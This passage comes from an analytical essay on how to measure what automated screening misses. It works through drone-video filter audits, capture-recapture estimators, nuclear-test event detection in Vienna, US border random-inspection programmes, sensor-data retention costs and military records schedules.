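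A model that reviewed all 980,000 drone discards and wrongly marked one empty clip in 1,000 would produce about 980 false finds and at most 40 real ones. The total of 1,020 would be useless as an estimate of the number of misses, but the marked clips would make an excellent list for people to check, since checking them would take 17 hours and might turn up most of the misses. Nobody has shown that a language model can achieve such an error rate on aerial video. If it wrongly marked 2% of empty clips, as the filter does, people would have about 19,600 clips to check, which would take about 327 hours.

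Pinterest's results are weak evidence on that question. Its model uses a post's text and still images taken from any video, and a few stills can easily miss a small vehicle that is visible for three seconds. An agency would have to measure the model's errors on its own material. Dobi and colleagues recommend doing this on items drawn by the same random procedure as the audit, since a convenient test set can give the wrong error rates. Because targets are so rare, such a sample would contain very few of them, so it would measure false positives fairly well but reveal very little about recall.

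### Estimating misses from two detectors

A model that goes through all the discards is a second detector, and an auditor can estimate the misses from how much its detections overlap with the filter's. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then set their traps again. The share of tagged animals in the second catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) applies the method to counting cases of disease. Nuclear-test monitors also run a second automatic detector over their signals.

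Suppose a second detector searches all million clips and analysts confirm 300 targets among its detections, including 270 of the filter's 360. The second detector has then found 75% of the filter's targets. If it also finds 75% of all targets, the total is 360 × 300 / 270 = 400. In that case the filter missed 40 targets, 30 that the second detector found and 10 that neither found. This calculation is usually called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator (*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture*, 2017).

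In theory, this is a good use of analysts' time. If the second detector is as prone to false alarms as the filter, it flags about 16,700 clips, some of which analysts have already seen. Reviewing the rest would take at most 278 hours, or about nine hours for each of the 30 misses, and analysts would have the misses themselves as well as an estimate.

The calculation assumes that the second detector is as likely to find a target the filter missed as one it caught. Two detectors trained on similar images usually break this assumption, because both struggle with netting, shadow and vehicles absent from their training images. Suppose the second detector again finds 300 targets, but 290 of them are among the filter's 360. The estimated total falls to 360 × 300 / 290 = 372. The agency would infer 12 misses when there are 40, because the estimate includes only two of the 30 targets that both detectors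 missed. It would then report a recall of 97% instead of 90%.

As with two human reviewers, this can happen even if the detectors were built separately. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) makes the same point about independently compiled lists of people, and the 2017 paper notes that the problem is common in health and population surveys. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three searches in which the second catches 60% of what the first caught and 50% of what it missed. An estimator that treats those two searches as independent gives 95.4% as the share of the population caught by the three together, when the true share is 87.5%. Even this mild dependence makes it understate the uncaught share by nearly two thirds.

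New vehicles that neither detector recognises don't affect the estimate, which would still be 400 targets even if the discards contained 4,000 of them.

An agency can weaken the dependence by choosing a second detector that fails for different reasons, such as one that uses radar instead of video. According to the 2019 paper, the estimate remains unbiased if difficulty varies between individuals for only one of two otherwise independent lists. Netting that hides a launcher from a camera would then not bias the estimate if it did not affect the radar, though some targets will still be hard for both detectors.

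The only sure way to make the two catches independent is to draw one of them at random from everything collected, as the 2022 paper on disease counts proposes. That brings back the original difficulty, because 10,000 clips drawn at random from the million would contain about four targets.

### Using several detectors

With more than two detectors, an auditor can allow for some targets being harder to find than others by counting how many detectors found each one. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that needs only the number of targets found by exactly one detector, f₁, and the number found by exactly two, f₂. It estimates the number that no detector found as f₁² / (2 × f₂). Many more targets probably remain if most of those found were each found by only one detector, but few are likely to remain if most were found by two or more.

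Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested this on document searches. Four classifiers and a random sampler took turns proposing documents for a person to read. One collection had 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant, and the person had found 92 of the relevant ones after reading 500 documents. Of these, 40 had been proposed by only one of the five methods and 33 by exactly two, so the estimated number still missing was 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24. The estimated total was therefore 116, with a 95% confidence interval from 103 to 145.

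Chao's formula typically comes in a little low, because it gives a lower bound on the total when some targets are harder to find than others. Bron and colleagues tested it as a stopping rule in 2,820 simulated searches across 94 collections. Searches that stopped as soon as the estimate put recall at 95% reached that level in only 10% of runs, and their average recall was 84%. Searches that continued until they had found 95% of the upper end of the confidence interval for the total reached the target in 70% of runs, after reading 40% of the documents on average.

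No agency will watch 40% of its video. Relevant documents also made up about 2% of a typical collection in these tests, a far higher share than targets make up among drone discards. An agency could still run several detectors over the same week of clips and have people check only the flagged clips. An estimate of 200 misses would be good evidence of a serious problem, because blind spots shared by the detectors make the estimate too low. An estimate of 12 would be much less informative for the same reason, and the agency would still need a random sample of the clips that every detector rejected.

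## Where are rejected items already checked as a routine, and what turns up?

Two civilian organisations have spent 20 years or more checking what their screening left out, and both have published results. The International Data Centre in Vienna processes signals that might come from nuclear explosions, and its analysts review daily the signals its software did not use. At US ports of entry, inspectors examined randomly chosen travellers, including many they would otherwise have let through, until the pandemic interrupted the programme in 2020. The Vienna analysts look where they expect to find something, so they find many misses but can't say how many remain. The border programme's random samples can support an estimate of total misses if inspectors follow the rules.

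### From signals to a list of events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. The treaty's organisation collects data to verify compliance from seismic stations, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors, which register sound too low for people to hear. Most of what these instruments pick up comes from earthquakes.

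At the Data Centre, a computer first processes each station's signal separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one and records a detection when the ratio jumps. It also measures the wave's arrival time, its strength and the direction it came from. A second program, Global Association, then looks for groups of detections that a single source could have produced, given how long waves take to travel from each point on Earth to each station. It produces automatic event lists one, four and six hours after the data arrive.

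The discards here are the detections that Global Association could not fit into any event and all the stretches of signal in which the station software detected nothing. The centre keeps the recordings, so analysts can open them.

Analysts start with the six-hour list. They delete false events, correct arrival times and separate events that the software has merged. They then scan the remaining signals for events missing from the list. Ali and Alamneh describe the tools for this step in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*. One program calculates when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so analysts can look for matching signals at those times. Analysts also inspect the raw recordings by eye, especially after a large earthquake, when aftershocks overlap. They don't inspect all the unused recordings this way, so they may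 never check a signal that no tool flags.

The Late Event Bulletin lists every event that analysts accept. Those that at least three of the main seismic stations recorded clearly enough also go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the official list for member states. From 2000 to 2024, the Late Event Bulletin grew to 1,019,870 events and the Reviewed Event Bulletin to 815,005.

### A second program over the same signals

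In January 2018 all the centre's analysts began using a second detector, NET-VISA, during scanning. Unlike Global Association, which tries every point on a grid covering the Earth, NET-VISA starts from the detections. It treats each one as the possible first wave of an event, proposes a place and time, and then adjusts the place and time and reassigns detections to improve the fit. It scores each event by how much better that event explains the detections than noise or echoes would. The program learns the probabilities it needs from the analysts' recent lists and updates most of these probabilities every week.

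After reviewing the automatic list, an analyst presses a button to see the events that only NET-VISA has proposed. In a trial on five days of data, it produced 177 candidates, and analysts confirmed 75. They found about one real event for every 2.4 candidates, while analysts in the drone example open 55 false clips for every real one. In another trial, analysts ran NET-VISA on three days of data they had already reviewed and scanned, and confirmed 42 more events out of 116 candidates. Their finished list had been missing at least 14 events a day, although only six of the 42 were recorded well enough for the official list.

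In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200-day periods before and after NET-VISA's introduction. Scanning found 17.9% more events with NET-VISA than before, and the full list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. The automatic list became slightly shorter, which Ali and colleagues attribute to fewer earthquakes. Fewer earthquakes would also have reduced the number of scanned events, so most of the increase probably came from NET-VISA rather than a change in seismic activity.

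NET-VISA is likely to miss some of the same events as the software it checks. It uses the same detections as Global Association, so neither program can find an event whose signals the station software failed to detect. It also learns what an event looks like from lists that analysts built starting from Global Association's output. An estimate based on the overlap between the two programs would therefore probably be too optimistic, as with the two drone detectors trained on similar images.

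Another worry was that NET-VISA would overlook a secret test in a quiet region, because it expects more events in places with many earthquakes. Its developers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. North Korea's 2013 test received a score of 821.5 despite a location term of −12.7, so the evidence from the stations easily outweighed the unlikely location. If only three or four stations recorded a faint explosion, there would be less evidence to outweigh an unlikely location.

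### How much does the software miss?

Published estimates of the share of events that analysts add range from about 10% to 36%, mostly because they count different things.

*Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed count. Each event at the centre keeps its identification number when analysts correct its details, so analysts must have added any event whose number is missing from the automatic list. Between January 2010 and November 2022 they added 167,966 events, about 36 a day and 27% of the full list. The abstract of the same talk, *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses the same definition but puts the share at about 20%. The 27% is the better figure because the abstract gives no dates or totals.

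Wang and colleagues also compared the two lists using software that matches events by their characteristics, and found that 36% of the full list had no counterpart on the automatic one. One likely reason for the higher figure is that analysts sometimes change an automatic event so much that it no longer resembles the original. Such an event counts as automatically detected when the lists are matched by identification number, but not when they are matched by characteristics.

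Ali and Alamneh's figures are lower, at 17 to 21%. Their 17% is a share of the official list, which leaves out many of the small events that analysts add. In the five-day NET-VISA trial, only 33 of the 75 confirmed events (44%) met the official standard, compared with 80% of all events on the full list since 2000. If 27 of every 100 events on the full list are additions and 44% of those meet the official standard, about 12 of the 80 official events are additions. That is 15%, close to Ali and Alamneh's 17%. Ali and Alamneh also count only events found by scanning, while analysts add some others when they review the automatic list.

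In *The Iterative Processing Framework*, a poster from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues show that analysts' additions grew from about 10% of the full event list in 2001 to about 30% in 2017. They also report that analysts reject about 43% of the automatic events as false. That 43% is a share of the automatic list and measures false alarms, so it can't be added to the share of missed events or compared with it directly. The figures are consistent, though. Analysts keep 57 of every 100 automatic events. From 2018 to early 2021, the full list held about 82 events for every 100 on the automatic list, so analysts must have added about 25, or about 30% of the 82.

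The rise since 2001 could have happened without the software getting worse. Global Association ran for years with only minor changes while new stations came online, so it had more signals to sort, and analysts had more evidence of small events. Analysts also got better search tools. A check finds more misses when people look harder, so an agency that improves its audit should expect its filter to seem worse at first.

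Even the analysts' full list is far from complete. For the first two weeks of May 2010, an expert compiled a much more detailed list of 11,378 events from the same network. Tibi and colleagues found that the analysts' list lacked 9,802 of them, or 86%. The automatic list lacked fewer, which suggests that some of the events the analysts had rejected were real but too poorly recorded to meet the centre's criteria. Most of the 9,802 would be of little use in monitoring the treaty, and the number of events rises so steeply at lower magnitudes that the centre has chosen not to pursue them all. The automatic list's recall therefore depends on which events the centre decides to count. It is about 70% against the analysts' list and well under 20% against the expert's.

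### Small events, noisy places and one larger miss

Most of the seismic events that analysts add are small, with magnitudes centred on about 3.5. Ali and Alamneh say the great majority of scanned events are below 4.0. Missed events are often in regions with high background noise. Wang and colleagues found that half of the additions they counted had fewer than four contributing stations, and 90% had fewer than eight. They also report that most additions are infrasound events, so the magnitudes describe only part of what the software misses. Two infrasound stations are enough to put an event on the full list but not on the official one, which is probably another reason additions make up a smaller share of the official list than of the full one.

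The automatic lists have included all six North Korean nuclear tests, starting with the magnitude 4.1 test in 2006. This is reassuring about tests of that size, but six detections out of six are compatible with a true recall as low as 61%, and all six tests were announced explosions that many stations recorded.

The software can also miss larger events. Wang and colleagues examined a magnitude 4.4 event off the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations had detected. Global Association included it in the one-hour list but dropped it from the four-hour and six-hour lists. The software had misidentified the type of seismic wave at all but one of the stations, which makes the arrival times hard to match to a single source.

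To see whether the problem recurred, Wang and colleagues looked at 4,845 earlier events in the area. At the station at La Paz in Bolivia, analysts had identified 1,913 arrivals as a wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle, but the software had given that label to only 130. At two other stations, the software had used the label about two-thirds as often as the analysts had. The fault behind the single miss they first investigated had probably affected hundreds of other events.

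### What happens to the finds

Confirmed misses go into the lists within days, and the centre also uses them to improve its software. Rambolamanana and colleagues describe scripts that copy each missed event into a separate database, so that staff can look for common causes and adjust the automatic system's settings. Ali and Alamneh recommend using the patterns to tell whether the software failed to detect a signal, timed it badly or grouped it wrongly. They also track which stations provide the key evidence for scanned events, so that the centre can prioritise those stations for maintenance.

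NET-VISA learns almost automatically from the events that analysts have just added, because its weekly update includes them. When its developers chose how many days of past data to use, they weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list included 86% of the events on the official list, against 70% for Global Association. Of NET-VISA's own events, 53% had no match on the official list, against 56% of Global Association's.

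Replacing the main program has been much slower. Ali and colleagues recommended replacing Global Association with NET-VISA, which would give analysts a better list to start from and reduce the time they spend scanning. Ali and Alamneh, whose data run to the end of 2024, still list building NET-VISA into the automatic system as a priority. Sandia has tested another approach, using software that imitates the analysts by going back to unused detections and searching other stations' recordings for matching waves. Tibi and colleagues found that, over the two weeks in May 2010, this produced about 6% more real events than the centre's automatic list and 11% fewer false ones.

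### Random inspections at the US border

At a US port of entry, an inspector usually spends a few seconds on each traveller and sends a small percentage to a thorough "secondary" inspection. People do most of this sorting, but it has the same problem as sensor triage because nobody searches the cars and bags of travellers who go straight through.

The Customs Service started a programme called COMPEX in 1995 to measure how much contraband its inspectors missed. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began a similar programme, INTEX, in fiscal year 1998 to look for people not entitled to enter. Inspectors selected travellers at random and inspected them thoroughly. The agencies could then compare the violations found this way with those found by ordinary targeting to estimate what share of all violations targeting caught.

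Customs sampled about 12,000 passengers a year, or 33 a day, at each of its larger ports. INTEX sampled five travellers a day at a large port, three at a medium one and one at a small one.

*Customs and INS* (2001), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives both agencies' estimates for fiscal 2000. Customs estimated that it caught 15.3% of serious violations at land ports and 20.4% at airports. The INS estimated that it stopped 20.3% of inadmissible travellers at the land ports in its programme and 42.4% at the airports.

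Customs also calculated that targeted inspections at land ports were 12.6 times as effective as random ones. Inspectors can choose that well and still miss 85% of violations if they search very few people. If "effective" means violations found per inspection, and inspectors found 15.3% of violations, they searched about 1.2% of travellers (15.3 / 12.6).

### What GAO saw at two ports

GAO doubted all of these estimates after its staff watched inspectors at Los Angeles airport and at San Ysidro, the land crossing near San Diego. Customs' rules gave every passenger an equal chance of selection, but at one airport terminal, an inspector monitoring two lines said he always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, COMPEX left out pedestrians and buses, which carried about a third of the port's international travellers. INTEX covered only one of the four international terminals in Los Angeles.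 At San Ysidro, the INTEX inspector did not follow the computer's instructions on which lane to choose from and when. He said he had received no formal training and had never been given the manual.

The inspections were sometimes cursory. GAO's staff saw inspectors look briefly at a vehicle selected for COMPEX, apparently without interviewing the occupants or running the required computer checks. INTEX inspectors also skipped many inspections. In fiscal 1999 John F. Kennedy airport in New York carried out 95% of its scheduled INTEX inspections, the best record of any port, and San Juan in Puerto Rico carried out 45%.

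These faults can distort the estimates in different directions. Careless inspections make the agency look more effective than it is, just as inattentive reviewers do for a filter. If the random inspections at land ports had found only half of the violations in front of them, Customs' real catch rate would have been about 8% instead of 15.3%. Leaving out a line, a terminal or every Sunday could raise or lower the estimate, depending on who travels at those places and times and whether smugglers have noticed the gap. A larger sample wouldn't correct either problem.

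GAO visited only two ports and warned that they might not represent other ports. Both agencies accepted its recommendations to consider refresher training and explore merging the programmes. The INS then ended INTEX because it decided that the programme was the wrong way to measure the agency's performance.

### The land-border interception rate

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which took over the inspections in 2003, kept COMPEX. By 2019 a computer was randomly selecting vehicles that officers had already cleared, so the inspector no longer chose the line. An officer then did a standard series of checks. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) explains how CBP uses the results to calculate the land-border interception rate, its estimate of the share of major violations in private vehicles that officers catch. Major violations include drug arrests and seizures of prohibited weapons.

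CBP estimates the number of missed violations by multiplying the rate of major violations in the audited sample by the number of travellers who were not sent to secondary inspection. It then divides the number of violations that officers found in normal inspections by the sum of found and missed violations.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officers find 200 major violations in a month and let 970,000 travellers through without secondary inspection. Auditors check 10,000 of those travellers and find three major violations. This gives an estimate of 291 missed violations, so the estimated interception rate is 200 / 491, or 41%. If an auditor overlooks one of the three, the estimated rate rises to 51%. Even with perfect inspections, finding three violations is compatible with an interception rate from about 19% to 77%.

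GAO published its criticism without the actual rate, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, considered it sensitive. In every year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, CBP's target for the rate was lower than the result it reported, so it could meet the target without improving. DHS agreed to set a new target. The public figure was the estimated share of private vehicles whose passengers complied with the law, which was above 99% in each of those years. Like the filter's negative predictive value of 99.996%, that share would be high even if officers caught almost nothing.

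The rate also covers only part of the traffic. CBP had collected COMPEX data on pedestrians since 2015 but was still working on the data's reliability in 2019. It decided against auditing commercial trucks because violations are rarer there, which would require a large sample, and because each inspection takes longer. DHS said in its border report for fiscal 2017 that it had no method for estimating undetected major infractions, although CBP was already estimating them with COMPEX. The office that compiled the report had not known that the data could be used this way.

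DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) acknowledges that the estimates assume audits find every infraction. DHS considers this assumption more plausible for customs checks at airports, where officers search all the selected travellers' baggage. But random selection is more reliable at vehicle crossings, where a computer chooses, than at airports, which have no such system. DHS says the audits produce too few finds to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through the ports. Some reviewers have recommended a larger sample, but CBP says it can't inspect more travellers without slowing legitimate trade and travel.

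CBP suspended COMPEX at land ports on 21 March 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and reduced it at airports. Traveller numbers at all ports recovered from 180 million in 2021 to 320 million in 2022, but the programme stayed suspended while CBP reviewed its method. In GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), officials said the programme would not operate in fiscal 2026 and they did not know when it would resume.

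COMPEX had lasted about 25 years by then, so an agency can keep up random checks for a long time even when they delay the public. But each inspection produced little except a statistic that officers didn't need for their daily work. Scanning in Vienna has probably survived because it supplies events for a list that the centre has to deliver to its members.

CBP raised the share of passenger vehicles it scans with large X-ray and similar machines from 2% in fiscal 2020 to 8% in fiscal 2024, according to *Border Security*, Benedict's (2026) testimony to Congress for GAO. COMPEX was suspended at land ports for most of that time, so CBP had no random audits there to show whether the extra scanning raised the share of violations it caught. CBP does send testers through its ports with forged papers and hidden contraband, but it can't use those tests to estimate how much real contraband gets past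 its officers.

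## How much raw sensor data has to be kept, and for how long?

The nuclear-test monitoring centre in Vienna keeps its recordings, so the signals it discards can be checked later. A car that a border officer waves through is gone within a minute, so someone has to search it on the spot. An armed force can usually choose whether to keep its discarded sensor data for later checks.

To audit a sample of discards, reviewers need the data kept until they have drawn and reviewed the sample, perhaps a few days. Searching the data after an incident requires footage from before anyone knew it would happen, and testing a newer model may require discards from months ago.

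### What to keep besides the picture

A stored clip can show that a launcher drove past, but not why no analyst saw it. To explain the miss, an investigator also needs the time and place of the recording, the version of the model that scored it, the score, and the threshold in force at the time. A launcher that scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 would have appeared on an analyst's screen if the agency had set the threshold slightly lower. A score of 0.01 suggests the model doesn't recognise the vehicle. The agency needs to log every change to the threshold, which may vary with the number of analysts on shift.

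Three more items are easy to forget. The first is whether an analyst opened each clip, which separates the filter's misses from flagged clips that nobody opened and targets that a person dismissed. The second is each clip's chance of selection, if the agency keeps only a sample. The third is a count of everything the sensor collected, including the hours when a recorder or radio link failed, because an auditor can't scale a sample up to an unknown total.

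At one kilobyte per clip, these records take up one gigabyte a week for the million clips in the worked example, so an agency does not need to delete them with the video to save storage.

Archives often compress video in ways that lose detail, and a model may score the compressed copy differently from the original. An agency that runs a new model on old compressed video therefore can't tell how much of any change in score comes from the model and how much from the compression. If it also keeps the old model, it can measure the effect of compression by running that model on the stored copy and comparing the result with the original score.

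### What thirty days of video costs

The best public figures for data volume date from about 2012, when Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's head of intelligence and surveillance, said that two wide-area systems, Gorgon Stare and Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes a day. He put the combined output of the Air Force's high-definition video systems at six petabytes (6,000 terabytes) a day, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

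Amazon's list price for large volumes of ordinary cloud storage has long been about $21 per terabyte a month. The table uses this price for both figures and the worked example, and assumes that a one-minute clip is 150 megabytes, which is typical of compressed high-definition video. The last column scales in proportion to the price.

| | Terabytes a day | Terabytes in 30 days | Monthly cost of a 30-day window |
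| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two wide-area systems, about 2012 | 53 | 1,590 | $33,000 |
| All Air Force high-definition video, about 2012 | 6,000 | 180,000 | $3.8 million |
| Worked example, a million clips a week | 21 | 643 | $13,500 |

Archive storage is far cheaper, at roughly $1 per terabyte a month, but retrieving a file can take 12 hours or more. Amazon also bills for at least 180 days on its cheapest tier, so an agency that deletes data after 30 days still pays for six months. For the two wide-area systems, a 180-day archive would cost about $9,500 a month, less than a third of the price of keeping 30 days on ordinary storage.

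The six-petabyte figure is probably misleading. James equated it with 80 years of video a day, which would take about 29,000 cameras running nonstop. According to RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), the Air Force then had hundreds of systems that could deliver motion imagery. One explanation is that the six petabytes measured uncompressed video and someone converted it to years at the rate for compressed video. About 370 high-definition cameras running day and night would produce six petabytes a day uncompressed, but only about 80 terabytes compressed. If so, storing the most recent 30 days of video from all of them would cost about $51,000 a month instead of $3.8 million.

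Sensor resolution has increased since then. Sierra Nevada Corporation, which makes Gorgon Stare, now advertises an 8.1-gigapixel daylight camera. At one frame a second and one byte per pixel, a single aircraft filming round the clock would collect about 700 terabytes a day uncompressed, 13 times what James reported for the two systems. Storing thirty days of that footage would cost about $440,000 a month, or about $44,000 with tenfold compression.

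Raw radar and radio data are also bulky. A receiver that takes ten million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces 3.5 terabytes a day, as much as 16 compressed video feeds. Modern radars can have hundreds of receiving channels. Keeping only the detections takes very little room, but nobody can look for an echo that the software rejected.

These are commercial prices, and a classified system would cost more. A base near the front may also lack a line fast enough to use a distant data centre, since sending 53 terabytes a day would continuously fill a connection of almost five gigabits a second. Even so, storage prices alone don't explain why an air force would discard ordinary drone video.

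### One clip in a hundred, or everything for a month

An agency that only wants to estimate its miss rate can delete nearly all its discards. In the worked example, a random 1% of one week's discards is 9,800 clips, or about 1.5 terabytes. Watching them would take 163 hours, so four people could just keep up. After a year they would have found about 21 misses, enough to estimate average recall at between 85% and 94%. Keeping ten times as many clips would not improve the estimate unless someone watched the extra ones.

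An agency that wants a stratified sample should keep a larger share of the high-scoring discards. If it keeps all 20,000 clips that scored just under the threshold and 1% of the other 960,000, it will store 29,600 clips a week, or 3% of the discards.

A random 1% sample of one-minute clips is nearly useless for investigating an incident. If a bomb goes off and analysts want the minute when someone buried it, there is a 1% chance that the agency kept that clip. If an hour of footage would be relevant, there is a 45% chance that the agency kept at least one minute of it. But analysts trying to follow a van back to the house it came from need consecutive minutes, and the chance of having any particular two in a row is one in 10,000. Keeping a random 1% of whole hours would give a 1% chance of having the complete hour, but the estimate of the miss rate would be worse because neighbouring clips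 are so alike.

So reconstruction needs everything, for a fixed period. The table prices both purposes for the worked example.

| Purpose | What to keep | For how long | Terabytes | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a known miss | Scores, thresholds and model versions for every clip | 5 years | 0.26 | $5 |
| Estimating the miss rate | A random 1% of discards | 1 year | 76 | $1,600 |
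| Reconstructing an incident | Every clip | 30 days | 643 | $13,500 |
| Reconstructing an older incident | Every clip | 180 days | 3,860 | $81,000, or $3,900 in an archive |

The right length for the full window depends on how long after recording people ask for footage. A roadside bomb prompts a search the same day, while an informer may mention a meeting that took place months earlier. An agency can log the age of the footage in each request and extend the window until the extra days are no longer worth their cost. But analysts don't request footage they know is gone, so a log kept under a 30-day rule will make 30 days look sufficient. The agency also has to record the requests it couldn't meet and ask analysts what deleted footage they would have requested.

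A short window also works better if staff can save footage before the system overwrites it. When someone reports an incident, an archivist copies the footage for that area. A full day from one camera is only 216 gigabytes, so the agency can be generous about how much it copies.

### When the data never leaves the aircraft

A drone can record ordinary video on board, since those 216 gigabytes fit on a laptop's drive. Wide-area sensor data is harder to record, but the Air Force was doing it more than a decade ago. According to a supplier's announcement, *U.S. Air Force's Gorgon Stare wide-area persistent surveillance system taps mercury federal* (sUAS News, 2012), Gorgon Stare sent live video to troops while solid-state drives on the aircraft stored the whole mission without loss of detail. Crews handed over the recording after landing for archiving and further analysis.

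The Department of War's *DOW UAP D101 IIR Unresolved UAP Report Gulf of Oman 2021* describes an AC-130 gunship crew that reported unidentified objects and tried to save all of the sensor video, but the aircraft's recorder failed and the data were corrupted. A worse problem for an auditor than such chance failures is that the filter's own miss can cause a recording to be lost. If the filter overlooks an air-defence launcher that then shoots the drone down, the recording is destroyed too. Recordings collected after landing leave out such flights, so they make a filter look better than it is in defended airspace. One-way attack drones never bring back a recording.

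Sending a random sample during the flight avoids most of this loss and needs little capacity. The worked example's million clips a week are about what 100 cameras record nonstop. An audit of 1,000 discarded clips a week would take ten from each camera, or 1.5 gigabytes, which a modest link of ten megabits a second carries in 20 minutes. The processor on board also has to send the count of clips it rejected. If the link is congested, the processor should hold the sample until there is room, because dropping it would leave the busiest hours of the battle out of the audit.

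### How physicists sample what they throw away

Particle physics has the most developed version of random retention at the sensor. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Each crossing takes roughly a megabyte to record, so keeping them all would take about 40 terabytes a second. Electronics next to the detector take a few microseconds to reduce the flow to about 100,000 crossings a second. A computer farm then examines those more carefully and saves one thousand to a few thousand a second, and the experiment permanently deletes the rest.

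Physicists call each selection rule a trigger. The most familiar kind keeps every event whose measured energy is above a threshold. If physicists kept only those events, they would know nothing about events below the threshold and couldn't check whether the trigger was working properly near it. So they add triggers with lower thresholds and keep only one in N of the events that pass. This is called prescaling, and N is the prescale. When physicists count these events later, they count each one as N events.

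Physicists also use prescaled events to measure the main trigger's recall. In an invented example, the main trigger keeps every event it measures above 400 units of energy, and a second trigger keeps one in 1,000 of those above 100. The trigger measures energy quickly and roughly, but physicists can measure it much more accurately afterwards. They take 1,000 events that the second trigger saved, all with a true energy of about 450 units, and check how many also passed the main trigger. If 980 did, the main trigger's recall at that energy is 98%. Repeating this at other energies gives a curve that rises from near zero to near 100% around the threshold.

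The stratified sample described earlier works the same way, keeping one in ten of the clips just below the threshold and one in 480 of the rest. A low-threshold trigger misses events that register almost no energy, so ATLAS and CMS also save some crossings at random, regardless of what the detector recorded.

Two of the physicists' practices would be easy to copy. They record the full set of triggers and prescales in force for each short stretch of data, usually a minute or less, so anyone can calculate the weights years later. They also save a small summary of many events that they can't keep whole. A drone could do something similar by sending one still image from each discarded clip. At 100 kilobytes an image, stills from the 980,000 clips discarded each week in the worked example would total 98 gigabytes. The stills would miss some moving vehicles but would show a launcher parked in a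 field.

CMS also stores some data to process later, which it calls parking. In 2018 it saved more than ten billion extra events this way and analysed them when computers were available. An agency that is short of analysts could also store its discards and review them later.

A Higgs boson appears in about one proton collision in a billion, so the random sample will almost never contain one. To estimate how many Higgs bosons the triggers lose, physicists rely on simulations and on more common particles that look similar. Z bosons are especially useful because they can decay into two muons, a type of particle that the detector identifies well. Physicists pick events in which one muon set off the trigger, then check whether the other would have set it off by itself.

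An agency could use this method too. If the filter flagged a convoy because it recognised one truck, an analyst could count how many of the other vehicles the filter recognised. This might reveal an unfamiliar type of launcher travelling with familiar trucks. The method works without keeping the data the filter discarded, but it doesn't cover vehicles that travel alone, which may be better hidden.

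### What the published rules require

In the United States, a records schedule sets how long a federal agency keeps each kind of record. The agency proposes the rules on a form, usually called a Request for Records Disposition Authority, and the National Archives approves them. The public schedules for military video vary widely.

The shortest retention period applies to a Marine Corps terminal that lets small units watch video from drones and other aircraft. Under the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2015) for that terminal, video and its accompanying data are kept there only until someone has analysed and reported on them, after which they are considered "perishable" and deleted. The Marines wrote this rule in 2014 for video that a person watches, and it leaves open whether screening by software counts as analysis. If it does, the terminal could delete a clip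 as soon as a filter rejected it. The terminal may not hold the only copy, since the unit flying the drone could have its own.

The Army keeps some imagery much longer. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2017) for JAGWIRE, the Army's tool for storing and searching aerial data, has the Army destroy the master files after 15 years. It describes those files as mapping photographs and laser measurements of terrain, and it puts input data under a separate general rule. JAGWIRE also handles drone video, wide-area imagery and radar tracks of moving vehicles, but the 15-year period may not apply to the drone video.

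The Pentagon's general schedule for photographs and film, a *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2015) from the Secretary of Defense's office, requires significant combat footage to be kept permanently. Footage without a date, a caption or the camera operator's name counts as unusable, and the Pentagon may destroy it. It may also destroy repetitive shots of the same event, which would describe most surveillance video. But the schedule doesn't settle how long sensor data must be kept, because it excludes intelligence imagery and the agencies that handle most of it.

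The public record on retaining intelligence imagery is sparse and old. A mid-1970s National Archives *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* let the Defense Intelligence Agency destroy redundant aerial photographs of foreign countries after five years. It dates from the era of film and may no longer apply. For comparison, the National Archives asked in its own *Request for Records Disposition Authority* to keep routine security-camera recordings for 30 days instead of six months.

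Congress has set a clearer limit on intercepted communications. Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2015 covers private calls and messages that agencies collect without a court order or consent, when the collection is likely to include Americans. Agencies may keep them for at most five years unless an exception applies. The exceptions include foreign intelligence and encrypted messages, so in practice the limit mainly applies to material that nobody has evaluated or that turned out to be worthless. Another exception covers "technical assurance or compliance purposes", but agencies must report to Congress each year on who used the data. An agency could plausibly use this exception to keep an audit sample for longer.

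Reported retention periods have often been much shorter than five years. In 2013 the Guardian, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that XKeyscore, a National Security Agency search system, held the content of internet traffic for three to five days and the records of who contacted whom for 30 days. Some collection sites took in over 20 terabytes a day and could store the data for only 24 hours. In 2014 the Washington Post reported that the agency was recording every phone call in one foreign country and keeping the calls for 30 days, with new calls overwriting the oldest. Analysts listened to fewer than one in a hundred of the calls. Disk space was the limit at the busiest XKeyscore sites, but storing 30 days of their traffic would now cost under $13,000 a month at Amazon's price.

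### The case for deleting

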